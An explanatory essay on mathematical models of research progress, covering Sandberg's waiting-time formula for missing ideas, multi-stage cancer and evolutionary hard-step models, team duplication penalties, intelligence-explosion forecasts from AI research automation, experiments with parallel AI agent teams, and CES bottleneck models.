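His formula can also be right for specific ideas if researchers know what is missing. If the ten ideas must come in a fixed order, and everyone works on the next one until somebody finds it, the team never rediscovers anything, and the wait is again the sum of ten gaps with a mean of 1.1 years each. The formula assumes that no effort goes into finding the same thing twice. This is plausible for a team with a clear list of obstacles, but much less so for a field that doesn't yet know which obstacles matter.

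The result about long shots still holds when a team needs ten specific ideas, in any order. A very small team's chance of finding them all is close to (λNy/k)^k, which grows as N^k. This chance is about 2,800 times lower than when any ten ideas are enough, but doubling the team multiplies it by up to 1,024 in both cases.

In *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size* (1980), the economist Julian Simon gave a reason to expect duplicate discoveries to become less common. He assumed that each worker makes one new combination of two existing ideas in each period. If there are L workers and M undiscovered combinations, the chance that somebody else finds the same one is roughly L/M. Each discovery removes one undiscovered combination but can be combined with every older idea, so M grows much faster than L. Simon concluded that extra people bring increasing returns at first, because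 duplication falls, and then constant returns once duplication is negligible.

That argument supports Sandberg's formula only when any new idea can contribute to the goal. It makes sense for the progress of a whole economy, which can benefit from almost any invention. But a project to build one machine may need a particular discovery, which does not become easier to find as the number of other possibilities grows. Simon also accepted that returns would diminish sharply if everyone could identify the most valuable idea and worked on it, and each person were fairly likely to succeed. He considered this unlikely because even eminent scientists disagree about what to work on, but his evidence was mostly his own observation that simultaneous discoveries of important ideas are rare.

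### When ideas depend on one another

Sandberg extends the model to ideas that become possible only after others. Suppose a third idea requires either of two earlier ideas, whose waiting times are exponential with rates λ and μ. The wait before work on the third can begin is the shorter of the two, which is also exponential, with rate λ + μ. If the third idea requires both, the wait is the longer of the two, which is not exponential and has probability density λe^(−λt) + μe^(−μt) − (λ + μ)e^(−(λ+μ)t).

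If each of the three ideas takes ten years on average once it is possible, the third arrives after an average of 15 years when it needs either of the other two, 25 years when it needs both, and 30 years when all three must come in order. Waiting for the earlier ideas takes 5, 15 and 20 of those years, respectively. Larger networks of ideas soon become impossible to solve on paper, but Sandberg points out that they are easy to simulate by drawing random waits many times.

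He guesses that extra researchers would remain "exponentially better" in such networks as long as the probabilities and correlations are small. A version of this is true, but the improvement follows the power law rather than an exponential. For a long shot, the exponent is the smallest number of ideas that completes any route to the goal. In the example, the exponent is 2 when either of the first two ideas will do, so doubling a tiny team multiplies the chance of success by up to 4. When both are needed, the exponent is 3 and doubling the team multiplies the chance by up to 8. Alternative routes make success more likely but reduce the proportional benefit of extra people.

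A more damaging kind of dependence arises if nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose the rate of ideas per researcher is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.15 a year, which averages to the same 0.09. The ideas are independent given either rate, but to a forecaster who doesn't know the rate, a slow first idea is a sign that the others will be slow too. Ten researchers now have a 47% chance of success, slightly better than before. Doubling the team to twenty raises it only to 54%, instead of 98%, because ten would probably succeed anyway if the problem is easy, and twenty would probably still fail if it is hard. The same uncertainty raises the lone researcher's chance almost fiftyfold, to about 2 in a million.

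Differences between researchers can create this uncertainty. The formula depends only on the team's total rate, so researchers need not be equally able, and one person could supply most of the ideas. But Shockley's publication counts show how unequal researchers can be, and a small team's total may depend on whether it includes one exceptional person. Simon quotes William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one "ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

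### Several steps to a cancer

Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, used the same arithmetic to explain why cancer becomes so much more common with age. In their theory, a healthy cell becomes malignant only after several steps. If k steps must happen in order, each at a small rate u per year, the chance that the first k − 1 have happened by age t is roughly (ut)^(k−1) / (k − 1)!. The last step then happens at rate u, so the yearly rate of new cancers is proportional to t^(k−1).

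Death rates from many cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age between 25 and 74, which would imply seven steps. By this rule, a 70-year-old's yearly risk is 64 (2⁶) times that of a 35-year-old. Doubling the rate of one step would double the risk at every age, while doubling the rate of all seven would multiply it by 128. Sandberg's result about doubling a very small team has the same form, with researchers in place of cells.

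The idea that cancer develops in several steps has held up better than the number seven. Researchers still accept that a cell passes through several rate-limiting steps, which are slow enough to set the overall pace, but they have never agreed on what the steps are or how many there are, according to *What can we learn from the population incidence of cancer?* (Hornsby, Page and Tomlinson). Rozhok and DeGregori (2015) point out that cancers needing different numbers of mutations show a similar rise with age. The curve therefore cannot be a simple count of mutations.

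Part of the difficulty is that sufficiently fast steps barely affect the rate at which cancers appear, as *Multistage model of cancer development* (2003) proves mathematically. A process with seven slow steps and twenty fast ones would look like one with only the seven slow steps. There is also some doubt about what the original theory was, since Hiller found at least three different mathematical models credited to the 1954 paper and showed that no random process satisfies all of the paper's assumptions.

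### Hard steps in evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter used a similar model to ask how likely intelligent life is to evolve. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If intelligence needs n such steps, the chance that all of them have happened by time t grows as tⁿ. On most planets the star will make life impossible before the last step happens, so the rare observers who exist will tend to appear late in their planet's habitable period.

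The model also predicts how late intelligence appears. If every step is very unlikely, then on the planets where all n happen in time, their dates are distributed like n points placed at random in the habitable period. These dates divide the period into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, even if one step is a thousand times harder than another. The final gap is the time left after intelligence appears, so dividing the whole period by the time left gives an estimate of n + 1.

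Earth's oceans are about 4.3 billion years old, and complex life may have about another billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot. The whole period is then 5.3 times the time left, which implies about four hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how this estimate has changed. When Carter first proposed the model, scientists expected life to last another 4 billion years, which implied only one or two steps. With newer climate models, one study found that four steps fitted best, Carter suggested five or six, and another study found that as many as twelve remained within a 95% confidence interval. Revising one input roughly tripled the estimate, and even with that input settled, a single planet's history hardly narrows down the number of steps.

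Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the opposite approach and fixed the number of steps at four: the origins of life, of complex cells, of sexual reproduction and of intelligence. They then estimated how long each would take on average, starting from the assumption that every order of magnitude was equally likely. They found that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The size of the excess is uncertain because the dates can't set an upper limit on difficulty. Anyone able to study a step will find that it happened in time, however improbable it was. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the longest average wait that the starting assumptions allow.

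Histories of technology have the same bias. A historian who studies only completed inventions will see that each necessary idea arrived within a few decades, even if most comparable projects failed because one idea was missing.

Other explanations fit the same dates. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there were no hard steps. In their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the earlier life that humans required, and each became possible only when the global environment changed. The planet's slow development would then control the timing, and intelligent life might be probable on planets with a similar history. If several transitions had to wait for the same environmental change, their dates would share a cause, whereas the hard-steps model treats the waits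 as independent.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* lists another alternative, in which complex life needs a large number of innovations that each take time but lead predictably to the next. For example, 400 steps averaging 10 million years each would take 4 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 200 million. Intelligence would then arise about when it did on Earth, and would do so on nearly every similar planet. Four improbable steps could produce the same date, but they would make intelligent life rare. The paper still presents hard steps as attractive, partly because they offer the simplest explanation of why we see no evidence of intelligence elsewhere. That reason doesn't depend on the dates, which on their own do little to distinguish the models.

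### Counting the ideas that AI needs

Applying Sandberg's model to AI requires a value of k and a rate at which ideas arrive. People who expect advanced AI to be distant often argue that several fundamental ideas are missing. Others expect existing methods to be enough, given more computing power and many small improvements. In the model, this means that k is zero or that the remaining ideas are easy.

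A count of missing breakthroughs means little unless we define what counts as one. A forecaster who expects an average wait of ten years could model it as one large idea that arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, five ideas at 0.5 a year, or ten smaller ones at 1 a year. The mean is the same in each case, but the chance of reaching the goal within three years is 26% for one idea, 1.9% for five and 0.1% for ten. Counting a new training method as one idea or as several can therefore change a short-term forecast by a factor of more than 200. As with the stages of cancer, the useful number is the number of slow steps, because ideas that researchers find quickly once the others are in place hardly affect the date.

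In *What if we succeed*, slides for a 2013 AI conference, Sandberg called fields dominated by ideas "unpredictable by nature" and judged predictions to be good within an era of technology but poor between eras. The dependence on k may explain part of this pattern. Progress within an era may consist of many small steps, whose random delays largely cancel. A change of era may depend on only one or two discoveries, in which case the standard deviation of the wait is nearly as large as its mean.

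Since nobody knows k, a forecaster can average over several values. Suppose that useful ideas arrive on average once every five years, and that the number of missing ideas is equally likely to be one, three or ten. The chance of success within ten years is 86% if one idea is missing, 32% if three are and about 0.005% if ten are, for an average of 40%. Doubling the rate of ideas raises this average only to 58%. If ten years pass without success at the original rate, the probability that ten ideas were missing at the start rises from 33% to 55%. Using a single value of k would hide both how uncertain the forecast is and how much it should change with experience.

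Claims about missing ideas are easiest to test when they specify in advance what the ideas are and which abilities require them. If a system gains an ability without the idea it supposedly required, the list of necessary ideas was too long. If the ideas are unnamed, someone can keep claiming that three breakthroughs remain, whatever abilities systems gain. By 2026, AI systems could do many things that people had once expected to require new insights into intelligence, and much of that progress came from applying known methods with more computing power. This is evidence against long lists of necessary ideas, but weaker evidence that nothing is missing now, because using computing power effectively also required new methods.

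Computing power might also have had the role that Mills and colleagues give to the environment. If an idea becomes easy to find or test only once computers are fast enough, ideas will seem to arrive at random even though their timing depends on hardware. A forecaster who fitted a constant λ to that record would mispredict future arrivals whenever the growth of computing power changed. Adding researchers would also help less than the formula implies, because the ideas would still have to wait for faster computers.

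Even without such windows, the number of researchers will probably change, although Sandberg's formula assumes it is constant. When it changes, the total number of researcher-years replaces Ny. If a field starts with one researcher and doubles every year, it accumulates 127 researcher-years in seven years, more than half of them in the seventh. At 0.09 ideas per researcher-year, that would produce about 11 ideas on average, whereas a lone researcher would need about 127 years to produce as many. If AI systems can do the research, N could grow faster than any human workforce, and a large k would not by itself imply a long wait. How much the additional researchers, human or artificial, shortened the wait would depend on whether they found different ideas or the same ones.

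## Limits on what extra researchers add

Sandberg's formula counts researcher-years, so it gives ten people working for one year the same chance of success as one person working for ten. Real teams usually gain less than this from extra people because they duplicate work, spend time coordinating, and have to finish some steps before starting others. Researchers who think alike also tend to have the same ideas.

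Duplication alone can waste much of a large team's effort. One person can work through ten one-year projects without repeating any, but ten people who each pick one of them at random will cover only 6.5 different projects on average. A hundred people would cover nearly all ten, so ten times the staff would complete only about 1.5 times as many projects. A manager could avoid the loss by assigning the projects, but that takes coordination.

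The software engineer Frederick Brooks made the classic case that coordination takes time away from other work. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises the law as communication overhead that grows with the square of team size. It grows this way because n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair has to spend half an hour of it talking, ten people have 355 useful hours between them and forty people have 820, but eighty people have only 40, the same as one person working alone. Companies avoid this extreme by dividing staff into groups, so that most pairs never need to talk.

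When research steps must happen in order, neither good management nor extra staff can shorten the sequence. Four three-month experiments that must run one after another take a year, however many people the laboratory employs.

### A power below one

Economists usually represent these losses by replacing the number of researchers, N, with an effective effort of N^p, where p is normally between 0 and 1. (They often call the exponent λ, but p avoids confusion with Sandberg's rate of ideas.) Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) calls the loss "stepping on toes" and gives the old example that nine women can't make a baby in a month.

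The exponent p matters a lot when a goal needs several ideas. In Sandberg's example, a lone researcher has 0.9 ideas in ten years, and the goal needs ten ideas. The table shows the effect of adding nine more researchers for different values of p.

| Exponent p | Effective effort of ten researchers | Expected ideas | Chance of success | Researchers needed for ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
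| 1 | 10 | 9.0 | 41% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.4% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.07% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.01% | 316 |

Forecasters of AI progress have used exponents as low as 0.4, but measured values are scarce and hard to interpret. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's 2025 central estimates for three subfields of AI average 1.40. Taken literally, an exponent of 1.40 means that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect.

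There are good reasons not to take Ho and Whitfill's estimate literally. They counted researchers using the author lists of published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Computing power was also growing rapidly at the time, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra computing power. Ho and Whitfill consider the data shaky and call for experiments.

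### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress can also slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first. This effect differs from duplication, which depends on how many people work at the same time. A small team that works for longer duplicates less work, but it still runs out of easy ideas.

The usual model combines the two effects. A technology at level A grows at a rate proportional to N^p / A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effective effort also doubles. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep the technology growing exponentially. The OECD says that *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) tested for the second case, and that many researchers do not frame the question this way.

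Bloom and colleagues found that ideas were getting harder to find. Computer hardware, farming and medicine have each needed much more research labour over time to keep improving at the same pace. Some economists dispute this reading in two later papers, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* and Ando, Bessen and Wang's *The Rising Returns to R&D: Ideas Are Not Getting Harder to Find* (2025). An economy can slow down even if its researchers are as inventive as ever, for example if companies get worse at turning inventions into output.

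A historical record of steady growth is not enough to separate the effect of duplication from that of ideas getting harder. For growth to stay constant, p times the growth rate of the research workforce must equal β times the growth rate of the technology, so the record determines only the ratio p/β. If a field's workforce grows by 4% a year and its technology by 2%, the ratio is 0.5. This is equally consistent with no duplication and ideas that get harder quickly (p = 1, β = 2) or heavy duplication and ideas that get harder more slowly (p = 0.5, β = 1). But if the workforce suddenly became ten times larger, progress would at first be 10 times as fast with no duplication and 3.2 times as fast with heavy duplication.

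### When AI progress supplies the researchers

The size of the research workforce has so far depended on money and education. If AI systems could do all AI research, the size of the workforce would also depend on the research itself, because better software would let the same computers run more or better AI researchers. Those AI researchers would improve the software further, and so on. Researchers call a runaway version of this process a software intelligence explosion.

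Whether progress accelerates depends on the same two exponents. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to the quality of the software, N can be replaced by A in the model, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(p−β). Progress then accelerates if p is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = p/β is greater than 1. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes r as the number of times software doubles when total research input doubles. If r is less than 1, progress slows down even with a growing AI workforce.

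Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated r by comparing how fast AI software was improving with how fast the research effort behind it was growing. It estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, which was probably faster than research effort was growing, so r was probably above 1. The think tank's later report gave a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. It also assumed that r falls with each doubling until software reaches a limit. In its simulations, software delivered more than three years of AI progress in under a year about 60% of the time, and more than ten years' worth about 20% of the time. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the specific numbers.

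Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend well below 1. Using their average exponents of 1.40 for p and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

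Duplication changes this forecast even if r stays the same. If r is about 1.39 but p is 0.5, each doubling would take 91% as long as the one before, and progress would need about 44 months to become ten times as fast. The historical ratio may therefore be enough to predict that progress will accelerate, but predicting how quickly also requires the exponent p, which is much less certain.

The gain from AI researchers also depends on whether they are more numerous or faster than human ones. Forethought considered replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the cognitive labour. If p is 0.5 and the penalty applies only to the number of researchers, not their speed, effective effort rises by a factor of 30 × √30, or about 164. Running 900 systems at human speed would raise it only 30 times. A severe penalty for working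 in parallel therefore limits AI researchers less if computing power can be used to make them faster.

All these calculations concern full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. By their figures, raising the index by one point takes about a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, so 15% more effort yields about 15% more efficiency. A one-point gain must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to accelerate without outside help. They estimated the actual effect at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and thought it was rising.

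*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a different objection, that the standard model implausibly implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. The paper separates progress that lets AI do more research tasks from progress that lets it do the same tasks with less computing power. Greater efficiency adds researchers without making any of them more able. If there are problems that no number of mediocre researchers can solve, counting researchers undervalues gains in ability and overvalues gains in efficiency.

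### A ceiling on parallel work

N^p has no maximum. Even if p is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more speeds it up further. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, rejects the assumption that this speedup has no limit in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and an accompanying report. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

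Trammell proposes instead that effective research input equals either raw input (such as researchers and computers) or "parallelization technology", whichever is smaller. Parallelization technology means everything that lets people divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. If a laboratory's tools let it use 5,000 researchers at once, growing from 500 to 5,000 helps, but growing from 5,000 to 50,000 adds nothing until the tools improve. Under the usual formula with p = 0.5, the second expansion would make progress 3.2 times as fast.

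Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this ceiling has. If so, the historical data used to estimate r contain little information about where the ceiling is, because few fields ever reached it.

Trammell sees two sources of the ceiling in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the number of computations that must be done one after another. Each step of a training run, for example, starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. According to Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, complexity theorists have known for half a century that some problems are hard to split into parallel parts. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without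 retraining it from scratch.

A laboratory cannot skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once, however many chips it has. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the equipment needed to store them.

The second source of this limit is the need to coordinate researchers' thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same code and experiment logs without years of education. This could greatly raise the limit, but only once, and a growing population of AI researchers might still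 reach it.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does the research:

- Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The ceiling never matters, and the usual condition, r > 1, still decides whether progress accelerates.
- It improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than the technological frontier advances. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
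- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

Chan and colleagues' exponents give rough numbers for these cases. If the ceiling limits research and doubles whenever software quality doubles, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, as it would without a ceiling. If the ceiling rises by only 74% per doubling, each doubling takes 93% as long, and progress takes about 55 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. At about 65% per doubling, growth is exponential and never accelerates. Below that, it slows down. A fairly small difference in how quickly coordination improves can therefore determine whether there is an explosion at all, and nobody has measured how quickly it improves.

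In Trammell's model, as in Forethought's reports, software cannot cause an explosion on fixed computing power if r is below 1. An r above 1 is sufficient in Forethought's reports, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on the ceiling. Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, and mainly disputes how confidently forecasters infer the explosion, and especially its timing, from past growth rates.

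Chan and colleagues, who consider an explosion possible and urge governments to prepare for one, accept much of this criticism. Citing Trammell's paper, they warn that the standard equations may fail for very large workforces. Economists have tested the equations on growth of a few percent a year. The equations also imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible if some problems must be solved in sequence.

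Other replies suggest that the limits will be weaker for AI than for people. If AI systems could share their internal states directly instead of writing messages, they might avoid most duplicated work, and the length of experiments would become the main constraint. The exponent p measured for human researchers may also be too low for AI. A growing field often has to hire less able people, which lowers the average contribution, but all copies of a model are equally able.

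### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model are also limited because they tend to make the same mistakes. If sixteen independent researchers each have a 10% chance of finding an idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 81%, but if all sixteen think identically, it is still 10%. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation. In the longer run, developers might train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

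As with sums, even a small correlation between researchers' errors cancels most of the benefit of adding more researchers. When n researchers each make an estimate and their errors have correlation c, averaging the estimates is only as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the average is never more accurate than that of ten independent estimates, however many researchers contribute.

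Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested groups of small language models that answered questions by voting or debating. The success rate of identical agents rose and then levelled off as more were added, and two varied agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Giving the agents different personas also helped. On the ARC question set, four agents with different personas answered 85.7% of questions correctly by voting, against 84.9% for sixteen with the same persona.

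Their explanation is that a group's performance depends on K, its number of "effective channels", or sources of evidence that do not repeat one another. In their model, the remaining uncertainty about the answer is at most (1 − α)^K of the original, where α is the chance that a new channel supplies something the others missed. If α is 0.3, one channel leaves up to 70% of the uncertainty and four leave up to 24%. Sixteen agents that reason in nearly the same way are still close to one channel. However, these tasks had known answers, and voting on an answer is quite different from a research project in which a single good idea can be enough.

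Two papers provide some evidence of the same problem in research tasks. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight agents worked independently on one research problem, settled into five different approaches and stayed with them. Their runs levelled off at very different scores, even after considerably more computing. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that parallel agents repeatedly built the same feature unless a separate advisor gave them different assignments.

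### Experiments with growing teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The fixed period matters because over a longer one, progress would also slow as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Trammell also suggests studying the past improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, researchers could have found them all at the same time, but if they depend heavily on one another, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

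In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents on four tasks, giving each arrangement the same total budget. This was a direct, small-scale test of whether one worker for four years equals four workers for one. On three tasks, the four agents did better. Their average score was 21% higher in a programming contest and 10% higher on an optimisation problem, and they made a piece of low-level code run in 14% fewer cycles. On the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, splitting the budget made no difference.

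These results are surprising because Sandberg's formula predicts a tie, and the usual penalty implies that four agents will do worse. The single agent seems to have done worse because it got stuck. As its record of past attempts grew, it made smaller changes and reasoned less. *From Search to Research* (2026) also found that parallel search beat sequential search with the same number of attempts, across 50 tasks of finding signals in financial data. Adding agents can also save time. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled a robot, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a successful way to train the robots.

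Studies of coordination give less favourable results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the number of exchanges grew as the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling a team multiplied its exchanges by 3.3. On a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each had too little left for reasoning. But that budget averaged only 4,800 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per trial. Chan and colleagues put a day's work by an AI researcher at around 500,000 tokens, so the limit of three or four agents may not apply to serious projects.

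Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on building web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept increasing. This resembles Brooks's law, but token use is a poor measure of what an agent contributes, because an idle agent uses few tokens. We also can't infer much from 32 agents about the far larger numbers that matter for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems. They divide the tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by those needed for a day's research.

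The best team size also varies by task, as *AutoScientists* (2026) acknowledges about its own teams of nine. How agents work together may matter more than their number. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents working independently. Sharing results without specialised roles was less effective in all seven comparisons.

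Tan and colleagues obtained a large gain from an even simpler change, periodically deleting everything their agents had recorded except the best solution so far. When four parallel agents had stopped making progress in the programming contest, another 30 attempts each improved their best score by 1.9% if they kept all their records and by 7.0% if they kept only the best solution, which also cost about half as much. A team of four that also shared its solutions and deleted its other records three times beat the single agent at training the small language model by about 2%. Four separate agents had brought no gain on the same budget.

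## Bottlenecks: when the scarcest factor decides

Coordination is only one limit on a team of AI researchers. They also need chips to run experiments, and if the chips are already busy, another thousand agents will mostly lengthen the queue. The chips are then a bottleneck, an input so scarce that increasing the others hardly changes the outcome. Models that only add or multiply inputs miss this, because in them an increase in any input improves the outcome.

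### One formula for three rules

Economists often represent all three cases with the CES function, whose initials stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". For two inputs, K and L, the output is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on K, between 0 and 1, and ρ is an adjustable number no greater than 1. If ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, output approaches K^a × L^(1−a), so the inputs multiply. As ρ becomes very negative, output approaches the smaller input, because a negative power turns large numbers into tiny ones and the smallest input supplies nearly all of the sum. With equal weights, K = 1 and L = 4, output is 2.5 when ρ is 1, 2 when it is near 0, 1.6 when it is −1 and 1.07 when it is −10.

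Many papers report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. It measures how much a firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, a cost-minimising firm will use about 2% more machines per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 (ρ above 0) and complements if it is below 1 (ρ below 0).

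In the debate about AI research, K is computing power, L is research labour and Y is the speed of software progress. Suppose that all three equal 1 today, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. If labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and Y approaches (1/2)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32, so progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the speed for other values of ρ.

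| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500,000 | No limit |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Very negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which get much less attention than ρ. If ρ is −0.2 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. With a weight of one third, it is 3⁵, or 243.

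### Amdahl's law and the O-ring

Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if a fraction f of a process's original running time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. For example, if the part of a program that takes 90% of the running time becomes ten times as fast, the program becomes 5.3 times as fast. If that part becomes a hundred times as fast, the program becomes 9.2 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the rest would take as long as before, so the program can't become more than ten times as fast. Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the law is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, which is the CES function with ρ = −1.

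The law assumes the steps stay the same, which is reasonable for a fixed program but less so for research. A scientist whose simulations took no time could run far more of them and skip some slow laboratory work.

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, concerns mistakes instead of speed. Making an item requires many tasks, and its expected value is proportional to the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one task with zero quality makes the whole item worthless. With ten tasks, the item has about 90% of its maximum expected value if each task is done at 99% quality, but about 60% if each is done at 95%.

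Kremer's rule multiplies workers' qualities to get a product's value, so good workers add the most value alongside other good workers. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5, and each product needs two workers. Pairing like with like gives a total value of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer's rule is milder than one in which the scarcest input alone determines output, because improving a strong task still raises the product's value unless another task has failed completely.

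*The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off* (Benzell and Brynjolfsson, 2021) uses the stricter rule. In its model, a product's quality is its maximum possible quality multiplied by the score of its worst step. Each step's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the worst of M steps has an average score of 1/(M + 1), which is a half for one step, a tenth for nine and a hundredth for 99. Adding steps can raise the maximum quality, but it also gives the maker more places to fail. It raises average quality only if the maximum grows proportionally faster than M + 1.

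In their example, a watchmaker must adjust every part and align it with every other part. A watch with N parts has N + N(N − 1)/2 points of failure, which is 55 for ten parts and 210 for twenty. The twenty-part watch is therefore worth attempting only if a perfect one would be at least 3.8 times as good as a perfect ten-part watch.

Dividing the watch into modules greatly reduces the number of points of failure. A hundred parts that all have to fit one another have 5,050. If the watchmaker builds twenty modules of five parts, and aligns the parts within each module and then the modules with one another, there are only 490, and the average score of the worst step rises about tenfold. Sometimes a new design removes much of the complexity. Benzell and Brynjolfsson compare a propeller engine, which had 196 labelled parts in its patent and produced 600 horsepower, with Frank Whittle's 1940 jet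 engine, which had about 50 labelled parts and produced 2,187 horsepower.

The model predicts that growing complexity will make companies more unequal in size, since a few get every step right and most do not. Payroll data fit this prediction in three of the four American sectors the paper examines. The exception is manufacturing, which counts against the model because the watchmaker's problem applies most literally there. Inequality between companies also has many other possible causes.

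### Weak links in research and in the economy

Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to AI in science. He divides research into tasks, some done by machines, and assumes that a laboratory spreads a fixed budget over them as efficiently as it can. American and OECD figures suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If ρ (which Jones calls θ) is −1 and the machines that account for this third become infinitely productive, progress is only 2.25 times as fast.

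With ρ = −1 and an efficient budget, each task's share of the delay equals its share of the spending. Machine tasks account for a third of each. If AI makes these tasks instant, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If they also cost nothing, the laboratory can spend the whole budget on the other tasks, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast again, or 2.25 times as fast in total. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, progress becomes at most 1.44 times as fast.

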